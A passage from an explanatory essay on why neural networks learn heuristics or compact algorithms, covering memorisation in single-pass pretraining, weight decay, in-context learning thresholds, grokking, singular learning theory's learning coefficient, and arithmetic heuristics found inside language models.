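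The same late preference could make a network depend more exclusively on a shortcut. Suppose two features in Woodworth and colleagues' model both predict every training label, and the shortcut is twice as large in the input as the more robust feature. The lazy solution, which has the smallest L2 norm, gets 80% of its output from the shortcut and 20% from the robust feature. The rich solution, which has the smallest L1 norm, gets all of its output from the shortcut. Each weight grows in proportion to its current size, so an early difference between them compounds. From a starting weight of 0.01, the shortcut's weight grows about 70-fold by the time the model fits the data, while the robust feature's weight grows about eightfold and the robust feature ends up supplying less than 1% of the output.

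Lazy training does not prevent shortcuts either. The proof of gradient starvation covers networks whose features stay nearly fixed, and such a network may be unable to learn the better rule at all if that rule resembles a parity. In Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues' quadratic task, networks with worse starting features could even reach a lower test loss, because they had to learn new features. All of these experiments varied laziness on tasks without a planted shortcut. Varying laziness on data like Shah and colleagues' joined digits and photographs would test more directly whether rich training makes a network more likely to ignore the better feature.

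## Does training on each example once force a model to compress?

The networks that grokked were trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. Language models usually learn by single-epoch pretraining, in which almost every passage of text appears only once. Memorising a passage doesn't help if it never appears again, but this doesn't force the model to find general rules, because heuristics can also lower the loss on new text.

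### What a stored answer is worth

When a dataset repeats, a stored answer lowers the loss on every later pass, but in a single pass it helps only if the same or similar text appears again. Each step of gradient descent makes the text just processed more probable, whether or not that text will recur, and later steps tend to gradually undo that change unless more text reinforces it.

Some text recurs, such as software licences, famous quotations and copied web pages. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that language models are more likely to reproduce a passage word for word when the training data contains more copies of it, and that larger models reproduce more of their training data. Even in a single pass, a model can therefore lower its loss by storing common passages, though it gains little from storing rare ones.

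The loss also stays well above zero, because no model can fully predict the next word of a text. In modular addition, weight decay replaced the lookup table during a long plateau, when the training examples produced almost no gradient. The overall pretraining loss has no such plateau, so weight decay always acts alongside a substantial gradient from new text. But individual predictions can still become almost certain, and the training signal from those fades as it does in a small network.

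### Weight decay in a single pass

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text with and without weight decay. Even without it, held-out loss was almost the same as training loss, so there was hardly any overfitting to prevent. Yet the models with a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 finished with a lower training loss than the model without it.

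The researchers attribute this to the size of the training steps. Their optimiser moves the weights by a roughly fixed distance at each step, so the effect of a step depends on $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert$, the step size relative to the parameter norm. Weight decay keeps the norm down, which gives each step a larger effect. To test this, they trained a model without weight decay, adjusting its step size throughout to match the ratio in the run with weight decay, and got the same loss curve. Weight decay also helped keep training stable in the low-precision arithmetic that is standard for language models. With that arithmetic and a step size of 0.001, every run without weight decay broke down late in training.

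If weight decay only changes the step size, the circuit-efficiency argument has little to do with pretraining. But the experiment doesn't fully establish that premise, because two models with the same loss curve could contain different circuits. Weight decay also had time to remove something under D'Angelo and colleagues' default settings. With a decay of 0.1 and a step size that fell from 0.0006 to a tenth of that over 50,000 steps, weights that received no gradient would have shrunk to about a fifth of their size, so a circuit that spans two layers would have kept about 4% of its output. Weight decay could therefore remove a circuit that had become useless, but it would be much less likely to remove a heuristic that still lowers the loss on some new text, because the gradient keeps restoring that heuristic's weights.

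*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no benefit from weight decay in models of 1 billion parameters trained for a single pass through 96 billion tokens. Both ordinary language models and diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked words, converged faster without it. This conflicts with the lower final loss that D'Angelo and colleagues found earlier, although a benefit that comes from the step size could easily disappear when the step size is already well chosen. Neither study found that weight decay reduces overfitting in a single pass.

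### Capacity against data

Even without weight decay, a model might have to compress because it has too little room to store its data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and no rule can shorten it. They counted the bits a model had stored as the number needed to write out the data without the model, minus the number needed using its predictions. As the dataset grew, this total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

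Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of its training data. If 2 bits of each token remain unpredictable to a model that knows the language well, the training data contains 30 trillion bits of detail, about a thousand times as much as the model could hold. The comparison assumes that:

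- a figure measured on networks of at most 20 million parameters applies to one with 8 billion;
- it applies to text and to Llama's architecture, as well as to random strings and GPT-2's;
- none of the 15 trillion tokens repeats earlier text;
- 2 bits per token is about right (at 1 bit the factor would be about 500, and at 4 bits about 2,000);
- the model uses all its capacity to store passages and none for general rules;
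- one pass is enough to fill that capacity.

The last two assumptions strongly favour memorisation. In one of Morris and colleagues' runs with 8 million random sequences, the model saw each sequence about 256 times but stored only a little over half as much as it did when trained on smaller datasets. They expected the total to keep rising with more training. A model that sees a passage once may be limited by how little it can absorb in one step, long before it reaches its capacity.

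Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the model still can't store everything. When Morris and colleagues trained on real text, again with many passes, the loss on new text began to fall only once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a model that can't store examples individually has to share information between them. That is a form of compression, but the shared information might be a common phrase, a spelling pattern or a rough rule of grammar. A model can save a great deal of space by sharing such information without having one unified procedure for any task.

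### Memorising tasks instead of examples

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a controlled version of the problem in which every training sequence is new, though the tasks repeat. There is a fixed set of $M$ tasks, each a list of eight hidden numbers, $w$. Each sequence uses one task and shows the transformer up to 16 inputs $x$, each followed by the target $y = w\cdot x$ plus noise. The transformer has to predict each target from the pairs before it. This is in-context learning, because the model works out the task from its input without changing its weights.

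The transformer could store all $M$ tasks, check which of them fit the pairs it has seen, and average those according to how well they fit. This gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, but fails on a new $w$. Or it could use ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates $w$ directly from the pairs:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ is the list of their targets, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula is the same however many tasks there are, and it works for any $w$.

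The transformer behaved like the stored list when there were few tasks, but like ridge regression when there were many, even though the list would then have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues put the boundary between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Training on more sequences per task made the transformer rely more on its list below this boundary and brought it closer to ridge regression above it. Stronger weight decay lowered the boundary but made predictions worse. This suggests that weight decay can affect which solution a model learns even when no example repeats, although here every task came up thousands of times.

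The transformer seems to have switched well before it ran out of room. At the upper end of the threshold, the list would contain about 262,000 numbers. If the transformer's layers had GPT-2's standard proportions, they contained about 1.6 million weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, that is enough to store every number to about 21 bits of precision. A smaller transformer, with an eighth as many weights in its layers, had a threshold about an eighth as high, so it would also have had about 21 bits per number. The threshold therefore seems to depend on capacity, but this evidence comes from only two networks, and widening the larger one did not raise its threshold further.

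*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds similar behaviour in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. With 10 tasks, the test loss rose during training, and with 100 it fell throughout.

### Predicting the choice

If a transformer can store the list but uses the formula, some preference for simple solutions must be involved. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn this into a quantitative prediction. They treat the transformer as a mixture of a memorising predictor and a general one, and give the odds between them after $N$ training steps as

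$$\ln\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{general})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\bigl(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\bigr)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much memorising lowers the average training loss. $K_{\text{mem}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ are the complexities of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the transformers' predictions. The trade-off is close to the description-length crossover for shortcuts, except that doubling the amount of training less than doubles the evidence.

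The general predictor is favoured early on because it is simpler, but memorising becomes favoured as $N$ grows because it has the lower loss. This is the reverse of grokking, where memorising comes first. Adding tasks delays the switch to memorising because it lengthens the list to be memorised and reduces memorising's advantage in loss, $\Delta L$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term and halving $\Delta L$ would delay the switch by a factor of 16.

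Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and predicting draws from urns with unknown mixes of balls. With three constants fitted for each setting, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' regression predictions and did about as well on the urns. This strongly supports a trade-off between loss and complexity, although matching a model's outputs doesn't establish how it computes them.

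The formula implies that Raventós and colleagues' threshold depends on the length of training. Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues saw movement only towards ridge regression, even in runs four times their usual length. The clearest evidence of the drift comes from the urn task, so the two findings may not conflict directly. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorised more, as if width weakened the penalty on complexity. So extra capacity and extra training can both move a transformer away from the compact solution, even when it never sees the same sequence twice.

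These experiments compare a list with a formula. They don't include a set of heuristics that works almost as well as the formula on new tasks, so we can't infer from the threshold whether more diverse data would make a network stop using such heuristics.

### How many conclusions each fact supports

The number of tasks matters because each one lengthens the list without changing the formula. The number of facts matters in a similar way. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, gave a transformer invented facts that link two entities, along with conclusions that follow from pairs of facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The transformer had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

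The transformer fitted the training data within about 14,000 steps, but at that point it could answer at most 9.2% of the held-out conclusions. Reaching near-perfect accuracy on them took around 50 times as long. The delay shrank as the researchers raised the ratio of inferred to stored facts. With 18 conclusions per fact, the transformer reached 96.7% on held-out conclusions before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the dataset at a fixed ratio did not change how fast the transformer learned to answer held-out conclusions relative to how fast it fitted the training data.

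Wang and colleagues explain this by counting what each circuit must store. With $A$ facts and $\phi$ conclusions per fact, a memorising circuit stores $(1+\phi)A$ items. They examined the transformer's internal activity and found that the generalising circuit looks up one fact in its lower layers and the next in its upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of each fact, or $2A$ items. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) gives approximate thresholds of $\phi = 3.6$ for slow generalisation and $\phi = 18$ for fast generalisation. Memorising takes at least 2.3 times as much storage as generalising at the first threshold and at least 9.5 times as much at the second.

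Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with the idea of a critical dataset size, although they present it as a correction to that idea. In modular addition, every extra example is another case of the same rule, so a larger dataset always has more cases per rule. A larger dataset of facts can also contain more facts to look up, which a generalising circuit has to store as well.

A ratio of 18 is very high for this data. Each fact can combine with about 19 others, so the training set contained roughly 95% of the possible conclusions. Ordinary text probably contains a far smaller share of the conclusions that follow from its facts. The transformer also saw its data many times, and a single pass would give it much less opportunity to build either circuit.

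The generalising circuit is also less compact than it could be, because it stores some facts in both its lower and upper layers. The upper layers held copies only of facts that had served as the second step of some conclusion in training. When a question needed any other fact as its second step, the transformer's accuracy was still zero after 2 million training steps. Nothing in the training data rewarded copying those other facts, and a standard transformer can't reuse a lookup from its lower layers in its upper ones.

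### Signs of grokking in a language model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They used ten copies of the model saved during a nearly single-pass training run. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low, then matched groups of these passages with similar benchmark questions on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge.

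The model's answers improved well after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off. This happened at different times for different groups of passages, and the delay was longer for passages that took longer to learn. Li and colleagues call this local grokking, since the model did not begin to generalise on all the groups at once.

The comparison with modular addition is loose. A passage can count as memorised before the model has seen it if its loss is already low, and that low loss is then a sign of generalisation. Predicting a passage about mathematics is also a different task from answering a question about it. Finally, the researchers grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which partly explains any jump within a group.

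Their measurements of the model's internal activity are more relevant. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer sends a token to only a few of its many sub-networks. After the loss on a set of passages had levelled off, the model routed different passages through increasingly similar sets of sub-networks. This suggests that training continued to produce computations that different inputs could share, even without a large fall in loss. But a shared sub-network may still contain many separate rules.

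### When the text runs out

Single-pass training may become less common. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%. To study what happens when developers have to repeat their data, they trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens.

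With the usual weight decay of 0.1, extra passes or extra parameters eventually raised the loss on new text. The best decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, around 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. With those settings, larger models did better. So when examples repeat, strong weight decay again prevents overfitting that a single pass would avoid.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* confirms this on between 100 and 400 million unique tokens and adds another form of regularisation. The model also has to predict the next token when some of the earlier ones are hidden at random. In a simplified setting, the paper proves that ordinary training on repeated data can reach a low loss by relying almost entirely on details specific to each passage, and that hiding tokens makes the model depend more on features that carry over to new text. In practice, the improvement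 grew from about 0.006 in the smallest models to 0.03 in the largest, which had the most spare capacity. The researchers estimate that hiding tokens helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

Both studies measure loss on new text, so they are evidence of less memorisation but don't establish whether the models use fewer heuristics. Another result from Kim and colleagues suggests that single models leave useful rules unlearned. They trained several 300-million-parameter models separately on the same data and averaged their logits. Three such models together did better than the researchers projected a single model of unlimited size would do. Kim and colleagues point to an earlier theory that a single network tends to learn only one of several useful features, while separately trained networks learn different ones.

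They then trained one model of the same size to imitate all eight. It kept 83% of the group's improvement, so a network with 300 million parameters had the capacity for most of what the group had learned. Ordinary training had failed to find that solution for some reason other than a lack of capacity.

### What scarce capacity rewards

If a large model has filled its capacity, a compact circuit frees room for other skills. How much this helps depends on what the model would learn next. In the quantization model, where networks learn the most frequently useful skills first, the next skills to be learned are always rare.

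Suppose a model uses 100 heuristics for a task that makes up one token in a thousand, and a single algorithm would take up as much room as 40 of them. Switching to the algorithm frees room for 60 more heuristics. If each of those applies to one token in a billion, together they help with 60 tokens in a billion. An algorithm that was wrong on just 0.01% more of the task's tokens than the original heuristics would lose 100 in a billion, which outweighs that gain. But if the original heuristics are wrong on 1% of the task's tokens, an algorithm that corrects those errors gains 10,000 in a billion. With these invented numbers, the errors that heuristics make are a much stronger reason to replace them than the space they occupy, and there is very little reason to replace a frequent heuristic that makes almost no errors.

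A single pass also favours rules that apply to many examples, because the model has more chances to learn them. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another. If such a product came up once in every million tokens, 15 trillion tokens would contain 15 million of them, but only about 18 for each pair of numbers. A model that stored the products separately would have to learn each one from those few occurrences, scattered across the run, whereas it could learn a general procedure from all 15 million. But it could also use all 15 million to learn a partial rule, such as working out the last digit of the product from the last digits of the two numbers. That rule needs a table of only 100 entries, and it starts to lower the loss long before the model can multiply.

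## What does singular learning theory predict about which solution wins?

The volume argument is based on how many weight settings compute each function, so it can't distinguish a lookup table from an algorithm that gives the same answers. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory compares regions of weight space instead. In this theory, a solution is simple if many of the weight settings around it do almost as well. The theory predicts how a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all weight settings and gives more to those that predict the data better, trades simplicity against accuracy.

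### Counting nearly optimal settings

Roughly speaking, a model is singular if there are many ways to vary its weights without changing the function it computes. Neural networks are singular. For instance, if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure the complexity of a solution $w^*$ at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. (This is the same Furman who wrote the essay on program synthesis.) Draw a small ball around $w^*$ and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings inside it whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume:

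$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

This omits a logarithmic factor that appears in some cases. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, not the weight-decay strength, which is also written $\lambda$.

Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The region where the loss is below $\epsilon$ is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$, and halving $\epsilon$ halves the area. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$ instead, $\lambda = 1/4$, and halving $\epsilon$ removes only about 16% of the area.

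In an ordinary statistical model with $d$ weights, each weight adds $1/2$ to $\lambda$, so $\lambda = d/2$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. In a singular model, $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$ and often less. "Simpler" therefore means a lower $\lambda$, not fewer parameters (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

### Accuracy against simplicity

The Bayesian posterior gives each weight setting a probability that depends on how well it predicts the $n$ training examples. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of the total weight that the posterior gives it, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. To leading order,

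$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the loss per example at the best point in the region. The formula holds for large $n$ and leaves out smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the size of the region.

Compare a solution that has a loss of 0.010 and $\lambda = 50$ with one that has a loss of 0.008 and $\lambda = 200$:

| Training examples | Free energy, loss 0.010 and λ = 50 | Free energy, loss 0.008 and λ = 200 |
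|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 561 | 1,922 |
| 100,000 | 1,576 | 3,103 |
| 1,040,000 | 11,093 | 11,091 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,806 | 83,224 |

The posterior puts more probability on the simpler solution up to about 1.04 million examples, and on the more accurate one after that. The switch is abrupt because probability falls exponentially with free energy. Near that point, 1% more data changes the odds by a factor of about 200 million.

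If the two solutions had the same loss, the $nL$ terms would cancel and the gap would be $150 \ln n$. A compact algorithm that fits the data as well as a set of heuristics is therefore preferred at every dataset size if its $\lambda$ is lower. When the losses differ, the difference in $nL$ eventually outgrows the difference in $\lambda \ln n$, so more data favours accuracy over simplicity. If the heuristics are even slightly more accurate, they win with enough data, however complicated they are.

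Marty and colleagues' crossover between a shortcut and a robust rule has the same form, but they treat the model's length as fixed. In singular learning theory, that length grows with $\ln n$, because the learner must specify the weights more precisely when there is more data.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

Mathematicians can calculate $\lambda$ exactly only for small or very regular models. For other networks, Lau and colleagues disturb the trained weights and measure how much the loss rises. They start at $w^*$ and take many small gradient steps with random noise added, while an extra term pulls the weights back towards $w^*$ like a spring. This procedure is known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The estimate is

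$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\,\bigl(\bar L - L(w^*)\bigr)$$

where $L$ is now the training loss and $\bar L$ is its average over the weight settings visited. With 10,000 examples, $n/\ln n$ is about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.05 gives an estimate of about 54.

The best test of the method uses deep linear networks, because their true learning coefficients are known. These networks have several layers but no activation functions. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues also applied the method to ResNet18, a standard image classifier, after training it on CIFAR-10. Larger step sizes, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower estimate, $\hat\lambda$, and higher test accuracy. Nobody knows the true values for ResNet18, so these estimates are useful only for comparing similar networks.

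The estimates can also be badly wrong. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network that had grokked when the sampler was carefully calibrated, but 157 ± 57 with settings carried over from a different type of network. For a single unit that had stopped responding to any input, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient, and no choice of settings fixed it. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tuned the sampler until its estimates were stable, but a stable estimate may still be wrong if there is no known value to check it against.

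Another problem is that the definition applies only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Researchers often use the estimator during training anyway. For example, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks $\hat\lambda$ throughout the training of small transformers. A change in $\hat\lambda$ may then partly reflect a change in the loss.

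### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the free-energy formula on a network small enough for them to work out both $L$ and $\lambda$. The network has 18 weights and is trained to compress six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two numbers and then reconstruct all six. It assigns each input a direction in a plane, and in good solutions these directions point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon leaves one out.

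| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon that always outputs the average value for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon's $\lambda$ is 1.5 higher than the plain pentagon's because the hexagon fixes three more weights, each of which adds a half. The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets of each size, and found the switch between 600 and 700 examples. This is a good quantitative test of the theory as a description of Bayesian learning.

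Training the network with SGD on 1,000 examples gave a different result, even though that is enough data for the posterior to favour the hexagon. The loss stayed on plateaus that corresponded to known polygons, and each drop in loss came with a rise in $\hat\lambda$. But no observed run went from the pentagon to the hexagon. Instead, runs went from the plain pentagon to the version that outputs an average for the sixth input, which has the same $\lambda$ as the hexagon and a higher loss. To leading order, the theory therefore ranks that version below the hexagon at every dataset size.

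Chen and colleagues therefore propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which the posterior makes every switch between solutions that SGD makes, at some dataset size. SGD need not make every switch the posterior makes, since two solutions may be far apart in weight space or have a barrier of high loss between them. Most of the transitions they saw were consistent with the hypothesis, but their analysis was inconclusive for two.

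### Two reasons to stay at a degenerate point

SGD and Bayesian learning are different methods, although they found similar functions in Mingard and colleagues' experiments. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) distinguishes the two and describes Bayesian learning as the better understood for singular models.

In the discussion under his essay, Furman argues that Bayesian learning and gradient descent still both favour degenerate solutions, those with a low $\lambda$. A Bayesian learner favours them because they occupy more of weight space. Gradient descent favours them because, once a network reaches a degenerate region, the gradient does little to move it away. The loss depends on the weights only through the function they compute, so if changing a weight barely changes the function, the gradient for that weight is close to zero.

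This is a plausible reason to expect the theory's predictions to be roughly right for SGD, but SGD and Bayesian learning are not equivalent. A Bayesian learner leaves a simple solution once there is enough data to justify a more accurate one, whereas gradient descent may stay there because the slope is too small. This could have kept Chen and colleagues' networks at the pentagon. A simple heuristic could trap a network in the same way, even when a better rule has lower free energy.

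### When the compact solution is temporary

As data accumulates, the posterior moves to solutions with lower loss and higher $\lambda$, so a compact algorithm can be a temporary stage. Wurgaft and colleagues saw transformers drift from a general predictor to a stored list of tasks, which seems to fit this pattern.

Every sequence in those experiments was new, so longer training also meant more data. If the general predictor has the lower $\lambda$, the free-energy formula explains the drift, because the list's advantage in loss is multiplied by $n$ and its disadvantage in complexity only by $\ln n$. But Wurgaft and colleagues measured complexity by compression, so their results don't show which predictor has the lower $\lambda$.

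### Memorisation and modular addition

Grokking goes in the opposite direction, from a complicated memorising solution to a simpler general algorithm. Both fit the training data almost perfectly, so their losses are nearly equal and $\lambda$ should decide between them. If the algorithm has the lower $\lambda$, a Bayesian learner would prefer it from the start. The long period of memorisation would then result from the dynamics of gradient descent rather than from a Bayesian preference for memorising.

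Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) measured the difference in a weekend project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, and expressed their estimates as an effective number of weights. For networks that had learned addition modulo a prime $p$, the estimate was close to $8p$, twice the theoretical value for a network with a single trigonometric circuit. For networks trained on random operation tables, which can only be memorised, it grew roughly as $p^2$. Up to $p = 25$, it matched the number of memorised training examples, $0.8p^2$, apart from a constant offset. At $p = 23$, these formulas give about 180 for the algorithm and 420 for the memorised table.

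If each stored answer counts as one weight, memorisation is simpler than the algorithm when there are fewer than $8p$ training examples. For $p = 113$, that is 904 examples, close to the number at which Varma and colleagues' grokked networks lost much of their accuracy. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the two studies used different networks and 113 is well outside the range of primes that Panickssery and Vaintrob tested.

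Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tracked $\hat\lambda$ while training a two-layer network on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starts. The network had 1,024 hidden units that square their input. On average, $\hat\lambda$ rose and then fell as accuracy on held-out pairs improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. They calculated $\hat\lambda$ from the training data alone, so the held-out pairs did not directly affect it.

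The average curvature of the loss, a simpler measure, would have shown much the same thing. It also peaked before the network generalised and then fell along with $\hat\lambda$. The two diverged only after grokking, when the curvature began to rise and $\hat\lambda$ kept falling. A reader of Panickssery and Vaintrob's report objected that changes in $\hat\lambda$ during their training runs might just reflect the falling training loss. This objection is weaker for Cullen and colleagues' runs because training accuracy had already levelled off, but the loss can keep falling after that.

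Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for $\lambda$, but these don't establish that the generalising algorithm is simpler. For a network with $K$ hidden units, the formulas give a $\lambda$ between $p(2p-1)/2$ and $pK/2$ for memorisation, and $K(3p-1)/2$ once the network has learned useful features and generalises. For $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, that is about 2,800 to 27,100 for memorisation and about 80,900 for generalisation.

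The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the formula for memorisation holds the hidden layer fixed and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues describe the larger figure as a reference value, which would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct units. It would fall below the upper limit for memorisation only if the network used no more than 343 of its 1,024 units, and below the lower limit only if it used no more than 35. Yet in their experiments the final $\hat\lambda$ grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, which suggests that wider networks do use the extra units. Panickssery and Vaintrob found only a slight increase in larger networks. The case for a lower $\lambda$ after grokking therefore rests on measurements, and the two sets disagree about how $\lambda$ depends on network size.

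In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) compared $\hat\lambda$ with the variation between attention heads in how widely each spreads its attention, which takes much less compute to measure. Across 11 saved copies of a transformer trained on addition modulo 97, the correlation was 0.46. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.20 to 0.82, so the two measures might be closely related or not related at all.

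### Simple is not the same as short

A program can have a low $\lambda$ without being short. Murfet demonstrates this with a program that a machine reads one symbol at a time. Each symbol has a small probability of being misread, and these probabilities act as the weights. If a single misreading of a symbol spoils the output, the loss grows with the square of that probability, and the symbol adds a half to $\lambda$. If the program still gives the right output after $s$ misreadings of the symbol, the loss grows more slowly at first, and the symbol adds at most $1/(s+2)$.

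Suppose a program has 100 symbols and any misreading spoils its output, so $\lambda = 50$. A programmer then adds 20 symbols that run the program several times and take a majority vote, which protects the original 100 symbols against one misreading. Even if the new symbols are unprotected, $\lambda$ is now at most $100/3 + 20/2 \approx 43$. The program is longer and slower, but simpler by this measure. A Bayesian learner could therefore favour a solution with redundant parts over the shortest one. Murfet notes that nobody knows whether neural network training also favours such solutions.

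The learning coefficient is related to another kind of description length, the number of bits needed to describe a particular network's weights precisely enough, which is different from the Kolmogorov complexity of the function the network computes. Specifying a low-loss region to within a tolerance of $1/n$ takes about $\lambda \log_2 n$ bits. With $n = 1.04$ million examples, that is about 1,000 bits for $\lambda = 50$ and 4,000 for $\lambda = 200$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes this connection rigorous by proving that there is a code for a model and its data whose excess length, for large datasets, involves $\lambda$. It also studies how $\hat\lambda$ relates to practical methods of compressing networks.

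### One algorithm or many heuristics?

Whether a set of heuristics has a higher $\lambda$ than one algorithm depends on whether the heuristics are redundant or cover different cases. For example, let $x$ and $y$ be the errors in two one-weight circuits. If the network needs both circuits, the loss is $x^2 + y^2$ and $\lambda = 1$. If either circuit is enough, the loss is $x^2 y^2$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, the same as for one circuit alone.

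A backup circuit therefore adds nothing to $\lambda$ in this idealised case. Panickssery and Vaintrob's measurements roughly fit this. At $p = 53$ their networks learned between four and seven trigonometric circuits, but the estimates of $\lambda$ were all within about 10% of one another. However, networks with several circuits also had noticeably lower loss than the idealised case implies.

Heuristics that cover different inputs are all necessary, so if they use separate weights, their learning coefficients add up. A hundred heuristics with $\lambda = 2$ each total 200. An algorithm with $\lambda = 50$ and the same loss would have lower free energy at every dataset size. This resembles the earlier comparison based on parameter norm. If the heuristics share weights, though, their total could be well below 200.

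None of these experiments tested that case. The modular-addition studies compared an algorithm with memorised answers, and heuristics that work on new inputs could have a much lower $\lambda$ than a memorised table. To settle the question, researchers would need to estimate $\lambda$ for two networks that are equally accurate on new inputs, one using a known algorithm and the other a known set of heuristics.

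## What do transformers learn when the task has a short rule?

Some tasks are known to have a compact algorithm. Schoolchildren learn one for adding whole numbers, and Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line. If a transformer trained on such a task relies on heuristics, the cause must be the data, the architecture or the training, because a short rule exists.

### Many small rules for one sum

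*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied the language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. The models had no extra training on arithmetic and had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one step, without writing out any working.

To find the parts that mattered, the researchers replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network, which process each position separately, then produced the answer. With the rest of the network held at its average activity, this circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, as measured by the logit of the correct answer.

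Only about 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were necessary. Many responded to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. One activated on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. The researchers listed such rules and counted a neuron as following one if the problems that activated it most overlapped sufficiently with those the rule covers. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons met this test.

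Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because several other rules also favoured the right answer. The drop is good evidence that the neurons matter in the way their labels suggest. The 96% figure shows only that the researchers found the right components, since it doesn't depend on what those components compute.

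In saved copies of Pythia, these neurons accumulated gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. Removing the neurons relevant to a problem sharply reduced accuracy at every stage, so Pythia does not seem to have relied mainly on any other mechanism during this period. Some early heuristics lost their importance, but other heuristics replaced them. A different mechanism could have appeared and disappeared before step 23,000, when the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic was saved.

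Nikankin and colleagues also found that, on average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems Llama got wrong than to the ones it got right. On the problems it got wrong, though, these neurons together raised the correct answer's logit slightly less. Further training could therefore correct some errors by strengthening existing heuristics, without building a new algorithm.

### Numbers on a helix

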